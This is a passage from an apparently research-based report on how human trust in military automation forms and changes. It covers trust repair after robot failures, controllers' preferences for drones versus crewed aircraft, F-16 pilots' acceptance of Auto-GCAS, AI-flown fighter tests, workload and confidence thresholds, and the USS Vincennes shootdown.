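Nkusi and colleagues also compared a car that handled everything until that last failure with one that warned the driver and handed back control five times per drive. Drivers of the second car reported less trust on average, 3.21 against 3.54 on a five-point scale. Even limits that the car warns about seem to lower trust, but they can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups took part in separate studies, months apart, and already differed before their first drive.

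In these driving studies, the car worked properly after a failure but didn't apologise or explain itself. Other researchers have tested whether doing so speeds up the recovery of trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a construction robot was 65 out of 100 before use, 77 after a success and 57 after a failure. It rose to 66 after the robot apologised with a sad face, and was 61 after a second failure and apology on a different task. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust recovered almost fully when the robot explained the act that had damaged trust, but only partly when it gave no explanation.

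Across many such experiments, words do little to repair trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts at repair with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Trust may also be easiest to win back from people already inclined to give it, since people with high dispositional trust responded better to apologies in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025).

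Repeated failures make trust even harder to repair. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) reports on an experiment in which none of the repair strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after three mistakes. The participants may have judged well, since a robot that has made three mistakes probably deserves some distrust. Promises are particularly risky. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology. An army should therefore make sure an update has fixed a fault before assuring its crews that it has.

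### The sceptic who never switches it on

The sceptic in the example reaches a trust of 0.67 only because he uses the system 20 times. If he is free to choose, he may never use it. Suppose he thinks that he succeeds 60 per cent of the time by hand. By Lee and Moray's rule, he will work by hand as long as his trust in the system is below 0.60. His trust starts at 0.20, so he leaves the system off, *s* and *f* stay at zero, and his trust does not change. If somebody made him use the system, his expected trust would pass 0.60 after about 14 uses with equal weights, or about 23 with failures counting triple.

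Too much trust is easier to correct than too little, at least where failures are visible, because a person who trusts a system too much keeps using it and sees it fail.

An enthusiast can fall into the same trap through bad luck. Suppose she succeeds 70 per cent of the time by hand, knows it, and gives each failure three times the weight of a success. A failure in any of her first four uses then lowers her trust below 0.70, so she returns to manual control and never sees the successes that would have followed. If the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure in four uses is 34 per cent. At least a third of such enthusiasts would therefore give up a system that performs better than they do.

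Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Operators in Muir and Moray's simulated plant used the automation when they trusted it and chose to do the job by hand when they didn't. This correlation between trust and use doesn't show whether anyone stopped using the automation permanently.

Experiments on recovery can't settle that either, because many of them keep people exposed to the automation even if they stop trusting it. Yang's participants saw the aid's advice in every trial whether or not they wanted it, and Nkusi's drivers were told to keep the automation on as much as possible. Trust may recover less often in a unit that can choose not to use the equipment.

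Distrust is hardest to correct when a crew can observe a weapon only by activating it, because a crew that avoids using the weapon cannot see it perform well. One remedy is to have the automation display what it would have done while the crew works by hand. Another is to require a fixed number of uses in training. Sceptics who have to use a system will at least pay attention to it, since Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. But exposure will not persuade everyone. Four people in Guo and Yang's data hardly ever trusted the drones, even though they could not avoid them during 100 trials.

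### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds the same *v* for every failure, whether the system misses a drone or fires a missile at a friendly aircraft. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model distinguishes only success from failure and needs extending to finer grades of performance.

A rough fix is to give a grave failure more weight. After 100 equally weighted uses, the enthusiast's trust is 0.89. If the system then kills a comrade and she counts this as 100 ordinary failures, her trust falls to 0.47. She would need more than 800 successes in a row to return to 0.89, and she may never see that many engagements in her career. Ebinger's drivers recovered their trust quickly, but their simulated car hurt nobody, so they are a poor guide to such a case.

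The formula also leaves out why a system failed. If a gun misses because somebody loaded the wrong ammunition, the miss is weak evidence about its software, and a sensible user would discount it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues distinguish harm caused by a robot's mistaken assessment, such as failing to detect a threat, from harm caused by its choice, such as taking a faster route over a safer one. Better sensors might prevent the first kind of harm, but the second could recur even with perfect sensors, because the robot has weighed speed against safety differently from the soldiers following it.

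Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant, so their formula always counts old failures, even after an update has removed their cause.

Finally, *s* and *f* count only the successes and failures that the person has seen. Soldiers also hear about other crews' results, as the gunners at Fort Carson may have done from the operators beside them. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of model to teams of several people and several robots, drawing on how online buyers learn a seller's reputation before dealing with the seller themselves. Such reports could help the sceptic who leaves the system off to gain trust in it, since he can learn from crews who use it. They could also keep an enthusiast from ever trying the system, if the only report she hears is of a failure.

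## Does trust grow over years of use?

The experiments on single successes and failures lasted from a few minutes to about two weeks. Soldiers and aircrew may work with one type of equipment for a decade, long enough for engineers to modify it, for training to improve and for stories about it to spread. Two US military records cover periods of that length, one on armed drones and the troops who call in their strikes, and the other on F-16 pilots and a system that takes over the controls to stop them flying into the ground.

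Neither record is about an autonomous weapon. Human pilots flew all the drones remotely and fired their missiles. The F-16 system acts without human approval, but it only steers the aircraft.

### The controllers' survey

When troops need an air strike, a joint terminal attack controller on the ground directs the aircraft. A joint fires observer can supply target information but isn't certified to control the strike. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American controllers and observers. They published the first results in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in December 2017, arguing that troops don't trust drones, and several people with experience of drones objected. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) then described the survey in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*.

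Most respondents wanted a crewed aircraft when their own side was in danger. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes and disputes a passage saying that almost 90 per cent preferred one when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. Another critique, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), quotes a figure of 63 per cent for scenarios that were dangerous for both the aircrew and the troops. It also mentions an interview question in which controllers chose one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot on board over ten flown by remote control.

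Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can carry out a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use a drone for that mission. By Lee and See's definitions, the first is close to trust and the second is an intention to rely. The distinction matters because a controller may think a drone would probably hit the target and still ask for a fighter.

If trust grew with use, controllers who had worked more with drones should have been keener on them. The survey tested this in several ways.

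| Experience | Difference in preference |
|---|---|
| Had served in Iraq or Afghanistan | Not significant |
| Had directed an armed drone in combat | Not significant |
| Did an above-average share of control work with drones | Slightly more preference for drones (p = .308) |
| Had above-average contact with drone crews | Preference for drones doubled, as did having no preference (p = .1146) |

The p-value of .308 means that, if experience had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 31 per cent of the time. So the survey gives little reason to think that experience matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Suppose 150 respondents had above-average experience and 300 did not. If the true share preferring drones was 15 per cent in the more experienced group and 10 per cent in the other, a survey of this size would miss the difference about two times in three.

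The respondents also had little drone experience to compare, since on average only 20 per cent of their control work had been with drones. They had met the drone's crew face to face beforehand 6 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for crewed aircraft, and had spoken to the crew by phone 13 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for crewed aircraft.

Like the nine-country study of AI background, the survey compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they gained experience. Special operations controllers had worked with drones the most, but for security reasons the survey included no question to identify them. If they differ from other controllers in training or temperament, those differences could hide a real effect of experience or make one appear where none exists.

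Macdonald and Schneider suggest that confidence in drones may not yet have been high enough to make people willing to use them, and they say that these preferences can change.

### The drone crews' reply

Askonas and Howard doubt that most respondents knew much about drones. Howard had directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft in Iraq. He and Askonas write that before about 2010 there were too few armed drones for most controllers outside special operations to have worked with them. The Marine Corps still had none of its own in early 2018, so its controllers could seldom train with them.

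They also answer the fear of friendly fire with the record from Iraq and Afghanistan, where they count one documented drone strike on US troops and dozens of such incidents involving crewed aircraft. They admit that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. It may show very little. Suppose there were 36 incidents in all and drones carried out 7 per cent of the strikes, their share in one year of the later campaign against Islamic State. If drones were exactly as dangerous to friendly troops as other aircraft, they would have caused two or three of the 36, which is hardly different from the one recorded.

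Anderson's team includes several pilots of the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. They compared the survey with what controllers had actually asked drones to do, mostly in the campaign against Islamic State.

| Record | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sirte, Libya | Over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", some within 25 metres of friendly forces |
| Manbij, Syria | Predators and Reapers fired over 300 Hellfire missiles and made about 40% of coalition strikes |
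| US Central Command's area | Drones flew a third of Air Force sorties and made 7% of strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016 |
| Air Force strikes | Drones helped at some stage, from finding the target to hitting it, in 50,301 of 61,723 |

A danger-close strike carries a significant risk of injuring friendly troops, and the ground commander has to approve it explicitly.

The drone crews also object to the sample. The survey included observers, who can't control a strike from any aircraft. About half of the Marine Corps's controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, so they may favour crews like themselves. Some respondents worked at the Pentagon or in think tanks, and their experience of drones was presumably older. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which respondents suggest further respondents, so the answers may come from circles of like-minded colleagues. The statistical test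 compared group averages without adjusting for other factors.

These are serious objections to treating "almost 90 per cent" as the opinion of American controllers in general, but they are weaker reasons to dismiss the result, since a preference that strong would probably remain even if the sample were quite biased. The objection about observers applies mainly to predicting which aircraft controllers will request, because observers' answers are weak evidence of that. But observers are near the target when the missile arrives, and their opinion of the aircraft overhead is a real attitude even if they can't act on it.

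### Preference and use

The survey's 90 per cent and the 70 per cent from Sirte do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. In the survey, 90 per cent of people preferred a crewed aircraft in a dangerous situation, while at Sirte 70 per cent of the Reaper's strikes took place in such situations.

Suppose controllers make 1,000 danger-close requests and have every aircraft available each time. They choose a crewed aircraft 900 times and a Reaper 100 times. If Reapers carry out only 40 other strikes, then 71 per cent of Reaper strikes are danger-close, even though controllers chose a crewed aircraft for 90 per cent of the danger-close requests.

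The 40 per cent figure from Manbij is more informative because it is a share of strikes by all aircraft. But a controller can call only on aircraft that are overhead, and drones stay overhead for a long time, so the figure may partly reflect availability rather than choice. To separate the two, a researcher would need a log of requests showing which aircraft were within reach and what each was carrying.

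Anderson and colleagues argue that if controllers merely put up with drones because nothing better was available, the drones' share of strikes should have levelled off or fallen as more fighters arrived. Instead, strikes by both kinds of aircraft grew together, and the drones' share rose from 7 to 9 per cent, which supports their argument. But they attribute the increase to the fighting moving into cities, which has little to do with growing trust. A fighter's smallest precision bomb could kill friendly troops or trapped civilians beside the target, while a Reaper's Hellfire has a much smaller warhead. A controller might choose the Reaper for that reason alone, even if they would prefer its pilot to be overhead.

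Drones flew a third of the sorties but made 7 per cent of the strikes, which is about a seventh as many strikes per sortie as the rest of the Air Force's aircraft. Drones spend much of their time watching and often find targets for others to hit, so the lower rate is not evidence of distrust.

The strike records show that some controllers let drones fire within metres of their own side. If trust is the willingness to use a drone, as Macdonald and Schneider define it, those controllers trusted drones in the circumstances where the survey found least support for them. A controller can prefer one aircraft and still be willing to use another. So although the survey is good evidence that many controllers and observers ranked crewed aircraft first in 2014–15, it is poor evidence that they would refuse a drone.

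Macdonald and Schneider's 2019 journal article, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, examines how individuals on the battlefield respond to new technologies. A fuller analysis can improve on the magazine article, but it can't show whether respondents' opinions later changed. Lushenko later summarised the work as showing that preferences vary with operational risk, so that soldiers favour crewed aircraft when ground forces are under fire, and noted that drone operators contested it. On that reading, the survey is at least as much about how danger affects preferences as about learning. Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat the survey among controllers who serve as instructors and weapons officers. That would have been useful, but only questioning the original respondents again would show whether they had changed their minds.

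### Did the drones deserve more trust?

Part of the preference for crewed aircraft may have been well founded. In *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, a Washington think tank, accepts that the pilots of current drones see the battlefield through sharp but narrow video, and that a pilot in a cockpit takes in the surroundings much faster. In a confused fight, the drone pilot's narrower view and slower awareness can lead to attacks on friendly troops. Askonas and Howard reply that a drone can circle for hours, which lets its crew build up a better picture than the crew of a fast jet can. Both may be right, because a fighter pilot can see more on arrival even if a drone crew knows the area better after hours of watching it.

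Macdonald and Schneider wrote that better drones would not solve the problem, because troops wanted a pilot who shared the danger. Scharre disagrees and expects better drones to remove many of the concerns. The question about the A-10s was meant to separate the two explanations by keeping the aircraft the same and changing only where the pilot sat. But a remotely piloted A-10 might also have the narrow soda-straw view, so a controller could prefer the crewed one without caring whether the pilot was at risk.

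The drones and their crews also changed. A pilot told Askonas and Howard that the Predator of 2007 differed from the Reaper of 2017 as much as the Air Force's first jet fighter differs from an F-16. According to Anderson and colleagues, Air Force Predators had, since September 2001, received less than 4 per cent as much training time per flight hour as fighters. They accept that poor training, bad radios and immature tactics may explain why controllers once preferred other aircraft. If controllers came to trust drones more after 2015, some of that increase was a correct response to better drones and crews, and would have been justified even for a controller who had never worked with a drone.

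Much of this may not carry over to autonomous weapons. A controller speaks to a Reaper's crew by radio, as he would to a fighter pilot, and Anderson and colleagues insist that the relationship is between people. The survey's strongest hint of growing trust came from contact with drone crews, but a weapon that selects its own targets has no crew for a controller to meet.

### An autopilot that fighter pilots resisted

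Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up or blacked out in a hard turn. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pilots can switch off, is designed to prevent these crashes. When it detects an imminent collision, it levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

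ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from an air-safety society, dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier and says that it met "fierce resistance" from pilots even though it could save their lives. The pilots reasonably worried that a system that took control during a low attack run could spoil the attack, and that a badly timed manoeuvre could be dangerous.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives the best account of what changed pilots' minds. The researchers surveyed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base online, then interviewed them for about 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

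Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They tended to raise false alarms, and a warning could not help an unconscious pilot. The developers of Auto-GCAS made doing no harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and avoiding the collision their third.

To find out when an automatic recovery would get in the way, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From these flights the developers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

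Suppose the time budget in a certain dive is a second and a half. If the system waits until that interval begins, an alert pilot will normally have pulled up already, so the system acts only when the pilot isn't going to pull up. Earlier designers had defined a nuisance activation by height above the ground. Defining it by time worked better because, as Lyons and colleagues found, the same limit could serve for different aircraft.

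The ranking makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. A version that annoys nobody and saves 98 of every 100 pilots about to hit the ground would save more lives than one that acts earlier and would save 99 if left on, but annoys a fifth of pilots so much that they turn it off. The second version would save about 79.

The test pilots gave three further reasons for their trust. The system had worked very reliably in testing. Two chevrons on the display in front of them moved closer together as the aircraft neared the ground, so they could see when the system was about to act. It also pulled up the way they had been trained to. ASASI adds that the developers surveyed and interviewed pilots extensively and revised the design in stages. Niedober (2014) examined the same history from the engineers' side, including how the system's capability, culture and organisation influenced how trust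 developed.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The 15 pilots described their trust afterwards, and nobody recorded it as it changed. The Air Force developed the system and employed some of the researchers. The pilots also resisted an earlier version of the system and accepted a later one, and an important change between them was the removal of false alarms. They may have been right both to object to an intrusive system and to accept an unintrusive one.

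### From test pilots to squadrons

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots in ordinary squadrons, who had not helped to develop Auto-GCAS and had to decide whether to leave it on in real operations. The researchers asked the pilots how their opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether it affected how they flew. Some influences raised trust and others lowered it, but on the whole the pilots received the system well and trusted it.

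These results come from the first year of interviews, so they can't show whether trust kept rising, levelled off or turned into carelessness. They also depend on pilots' memories of changing their minds, and pilots who now like a system may forget how much they once disliked it.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. Ease of use mattered less, though it was moderately linked to how useful pilots thought the system was. This suggests that preventing a crash should increase acceptance more than improving a switch would. Because the pilots were surveyed only once, they may have come to consider the system useful because they were already using it.

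### What pilots learn from a system that rarely acts

A squadron pilot may fly for years without Auto-GCAS ever taking over. From these flights, the pilot learns a good deal about whether the system takes over when it shouldn't, but nothing about whether it would fail to take over when needed.

Suppose a pilot makes 300 low-level flights with the system on, and it never intervenes. If it intervened needlessly on one flight in 100, the chance of 300 flights without an intervention would be only about 5 per cent, so he can be fairly sure that needless interventions are rarer than that. But he has not learned whether the system would save him, because he never needed saving, and a disconnected system would not have intervened either.

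A pilot depends on tests and on other pilots' stories to judge whether the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 that the system was credited with saving, in Syria. By 2017 there had been four confirmed saves, according to ASASI. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later survivor, an allied trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and afterwards went to Edwards to meet pilots and engineers from the squadron that had tested the system.

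Such stories are persuasive, and they address the doubt that remains after uneventful flights. But they are weak evidence of reliability because a count of saves leaves out failures. Four saves would be an excellent record if there had been no crashes with the system switched on, but if there had been four, the system would have worked only half the time. The developers intended it to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, and the test pilots saw it perform at about that level.

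Test pilots and squadron pilots therefore trust the same system for different reasons. A test pilot has aimed his aircraft at a mountain and felt the system pull it away, perhaps many times. Lyons and colleagues thought that seeing the system in action was one of the main causes of trust, and recommended letting users see it. A squadron pilot who hasn't seen it act knows only that it has not interrupted his flying and that other people say it works. He may trust it as much as the test pilot does, but a single well-publicised failure would probably reduce his trust more.

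Pilots can also trust this system too much, even though it is very reliable. It protects pilots who fly as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who expects the system to save him will fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help him do so by showing how much room he has left.

Experienced pilots may be better at judging which machines to trust. A later study by Joseph Lyons of fighter pilots and drone swarms, described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, examined whether one unreliable machine lowers trust in the others around it. Experienced pilots told the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high functional specificity. Experience may mainly change which machines pilots trust, and this finding gives little evidence about whether it makes them trust machines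 more or less overall.

### Trust in aircraft flown by AI

Trust may develop differently when software flies most of the mission than it does with Auto-GCAS, which takes over for a few seconds. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They apply the dispositional, situational and learned layers of trust to the whole campaign. They criticize most models of trust for listing its causes as if they were fixed. They argue that changing conditions alter both people's trust and the level of trust they require before they will rely on the aircraft.

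A crew may take over in a crosswind without trusting the aircraft any less, just as fear of hitting friendly forces can raise a soldier's standard for a weapon. A three-year record of takeovers would therefore mix changes in trust with changes in how much trust the situation required, unless someone also asked the crew how much they trusted the aircraft.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, made pilots' trust an explicit aim of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which used dogfighting as the test case. In 2021 it described flights in a two-seat jet trainer in which a safety pilot flew as though an AI were in control, while a second pilot worked on a separate battle-management task. Sensors recorded where the second pilot was looking, on the assumption that a pilot who keeps looking up to check the flying doesn't trust it enough to concentrate on the other task. Muir and Moray had found,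 in their simulated plant, that operators monitored automation more when they distrusted it. But a pilot may also look up because he is curious or bored, or because his other task is easy.

The programme then moved to real AI control. In April 2024, DARPA and the Air Force announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots were on board and did not have to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This result concerns safety and does not measure how the pilots' trust developed. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of the aircraft's flight software over 21 test flights, so a pilot who flew both early and late in the series had in effect flown with two different systems.

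*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) concerns crewed fighters in which a tactical autopilot manoeuvres the aircraft while the pilot manages other combat tasks. It explores ways to calibrate the pilot's attention and influence trust without adding to the workload. How often the pilot should check the autopilot depends on how good it is, and never checking it is appropriate only if it almost never requires the pilot's help.

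### Why the same years can teach different lessons

The three groups of users saw very different things while they were gaining experience.

| | Armed drones | Collision avoidance | AI-flown fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Controller on the ground | Pilot in the cockpit | Test or safety pilot on board |
| What the user relies on | A remote crew and its aircraft | An automatic system | Software that engineers keep revising |
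| How often the user sees it act | Seldom, for many controllers surveyed | Often in testing, rarely in a squadron | Throughout each flight |
| Main doubt | Will it protect us when the enemy is close? | Will it interfere with my flying? | Will it fly safely while I do something else? |
| Does ordinary use test that doubt? | Only in dangerous strikes | On every flight | On every flight |

The last two rows may explain why experience seems to have increased trust in Auto-GCAS more than trust in drones. The F-16 pilots feared interference, and every flight without it gave them reason to fear it less. Many controllers feared what a drone might do when the enemy was close to their own troops, and a controller could direct 50 drone strikes on lone vehicles in the desert and learn almost nothing about that risk.

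This also casts doubt on the survey's measure of experience, which was the share of a controller's work that had involved drones. A few strikes like those in Sirte might change a controller's mind more than a hundred routine ones. If so, the comparison that gave p = .308 mostly reflected routine work, and its result is what one would expect even if experience of strikes like those in Sirte matters a great deal.

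It also mattered whether operators had to choose to use the system each time. A controller who avoided drones in dangerous situations would never see how they performed there, whereas an F-16 pilot who left Auto-GCAS on gathered evidence about whether it interfered without doing anything more.

Both drones and Auto-GCAS improved while people were getting used to them, so measuring the effect of experience would require comparing experienced users with newcomers on the same version. Experience with older equipment can even be a handicap. A controller who remembers the Predator of 2007 may turn down a Reaper because of faults it doesn't have, and a pilot who has flown ten uneventful years with a system has no evidence about the software that engineers installed last week.

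## How do danger, workload and orders change reliance?

A crew may use its air-defence system very differently on a quiet watch and in an attack ten minutes later, even though its knowledge of the system hasn't changed. Some of the difference may come from a change in situational trust, but circumstances can also change reliance without changing trust.

Danger, workload and orders can change how much an officer relies on her targeting software, even if she still believes that it is right nine times out of ten. In a busy hour, she may have no time to check its identifications. Near a village, where a mistake would do more harm, she may want stronger evidence before she acts. An order may forbid her to fire at anything she hasn't positively identified, or it may require her to use the software.

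The officer's own state also affects her reliance on the software. If she is tired, checking takes more effort and she may be less confident in what she sees, and both make her more likely to accept the software's output. A fight on another screen may distract her. A bad mood may lower her trust in the software even though she has learned nothing new about it.

### No time to check

Suppose each check takes the officer 20 seconds, catches four out of five errors and never rejects a correct identification. She can check every identification if the software produces three a minute, but only a quarter of them if it produces twelve.

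Out of 200 identifications, 20 are wrong. At the slow pace, she catches 16 of these and lets 4 through. At the fast pace, she checks only 50, of which 5 are wrong, and catches 4. If she accepts the other 150 unchecked, a total of 16 wrong identifications get through. She now relies on the software much more and lets through four times as many errors, but her trust in it hasn't changed. If she instead rejected everything she had no time to check, she would stop 15 wrong identifications but discard 135 right ones.

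Some evidence suggests that people rely more on automation when they are busy. *In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) cites a 2004 study by Biros, Daly and Gunsch that linked higher workload to greater reliance. The army aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues also followed more prompts to automate when they felt busier.

In their brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues note that time limits, difficult tasks, workload and stress can each increase or reduce the bias. One reason workload can reduce it is that using an aid takes effort. A busy operator who has to set up the aid, read its output and judge whether to believe it may find it quicker to work without it.

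### The map and the intelligence officer

Pearson and colleagues studied how people respond when a machine and a person give conflicting advice. They had 126 undergraduates choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bombings and insurgent activity showed that one route was clearly the safest. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route. The students saw the map first, the video first, or both together. After choosing, they rated their trust in each source, the workload and the risk.

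Students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. Those who saw more risk trusted the officer more, but trusted the map no more or less than other students did. Students with a more trusting disposition trusted both sources more, and disposition predicted trust more strongly than workload or risk did.

These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the workload or the risk. Low trust may have caused the higher workload, because students who doubted the map may have found the choice harder. Each student made one decision, online and in no danger, and a single question measured perceived risk. Answers to the workload questions were also not very consistent with one another, perhaps because one question asked about physical effort in a task that needed only a mouse. The "automation" was a map that recommended a route only by implication, so the result may not apply to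 software that names a target.

An earlier experiment by Joseph Lyons and Charlene Stokes did vary the risk, and its participants relied more on the automation when the risk was high. It had only 40 participants and did not measure their trust. Pearson and colleagues also doubt whether the human adviser's recommendations were consistent from trial to trial. Both findings can be true, because people may follow the automation in a dangerous situation and still trust the human adviser more.

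Evidence from people with military experience tends to show that they are less willing to rely on machines when the danger is greater. Ground controllers wanted crewed aircraft near their own troops, and Israeli personnel resisted an algorithm's advice most when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. But the uncrewed aircraft also had human pilots, and the Israelis may have rejected the advice because they objected to the strike.

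### How sure must the AI be?

As part of their survey of soldiers, Mezzacappa and colleagues tried to measure how the evidence soldiers demand changes with the situation. They asked how much confidence an AI would have to report before the soldier acted. One questionnaire asked 22 people 18 questions about three targets (a human, a four-legged robot and a vehicle) at different stages of an engagement. The other, a pilot with 16 questions and 10 respondents, described scenarios under two firing orders. Under "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, while "weapons free" allows it to fire at anything it hasn't positively identified as friendly.

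The soldiers wanted the AI to report at least 60 per cent confidence, and on average they required 70 to 80 per cent. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few people answered. They give only pooled figures, which do not show whether soldiers required more confidence for a human target than for a vehicle, for firing than for tracking, or under weapons tight than under weapons free.

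It would be a mistake to quote 70 to 80 per cent as the confidence at which soldiers would shoot, because it may be an average across different decisions. If the 18 questions covered six stages for each target, a soldier who wanted 70 per cent at five stages and 100 per cent before firing would average 75. The sample is also small. If individual answers typically lie about 15 points from the average, the average of ten answers is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

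These thresholds are closer than they look to the 90 per cent accuracy that soldiers in the same survey demanded in telling friend from foe. A soldier who acts whenever the AI reports at least 75 per cent confidence will often act on reports of 90 or 95. If the reports are spread evenly between 75 and 100 and the AI's confidence is accurate, about 88 per cent of the identifications she acts on will be right. But if the AI is overconfident, and only 60 per cent of its "80 per cent" identifications are right, her threshold protects her much less than she thinks.

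An order can change the confidence level an operator requires from an AI before she fires, without changing her trust in it. If she requires 95 per cent under weapons tight and 75 per cent under weapons free, and the AI reports 85 per cent, she shoots only under weapons free.

The soldiers working beside an autonomous weapon often won't decide whether to rely on it. Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, reports that soldiers mainly expected autonomous weapons to be kept at company level or higher, where experienced leaders could assign the weapons to smaller units as needed. Those leaders would then make the decision, and the squad working next to the weapon would bear much of the risk.

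### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, displays and weapons control and can fire automatically in some modes. In this case, the crew judged what the aircraft was, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

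The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

| Minutes after detection | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What happened aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
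| 4 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raises a hand in acknowledgement |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 6 | 14 | 12,000 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 7 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

During these minutes, the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers kept his own display on the boats, which he considered the more immediate threat, and relied on what his officers told him about the aircraft. He had under four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

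The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport where the airliner took off, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial aircraft. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the schedule the operators had checked.

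Their orders made waiting harder. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and US commanders had since received revised rules that stressed their duty to protect their units and did not require them to let an attacker shoot first.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The official investigation supports only the part about climbing. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

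Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian. An operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after take-off, and the ship's radar could not show how big it was. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

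The system did hold a clue in the airliner's transponder replies. A transponder answers a radio query with a code. The airliner's replied throughout in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, and on the tapes it never replied in Mode II, which is military. But Iranian military aircraft had used every mode, and some had followed civilian air routes, so a Mode III reply did little to show that an aircraft was civilian.

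The mistaken F-14 label also came from a machine, or at least from how an operator used it. His separate transponder display picked up replies from a selected area, which he had to move by hand. Fogarty concluded that the operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then did not move the area for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, and a military aircraft on the ground could have replied in its place because the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far that day.

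The crew therefore relied too little on the altitude reading, which was correct, and too much on the misplaced transponder code. With good functional specificity in their trust, they would have distinguished between the two, but they would have had to remember in the middle of a battle that the transponder display did not follow the aircraft.

### People vouching for people

The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the aircraft's altitude on his console. He passed on the operators' reports of a descent without looking, and later said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them". Rogers, in turn, had great confidence in this officer. So although the ship was one of the most automated warships of its time, the final decision rested mainly on trust between people.

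Three other members of the crew backed the operator who reported the descent, which must have been reassuring. Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. If each of the four would misread an altitude one time in ten, the chance of four independent misreadings is one in 10,000, but the chance that all four are wrong rises to one in ten if three of them are repeating what they heard from the fourth.

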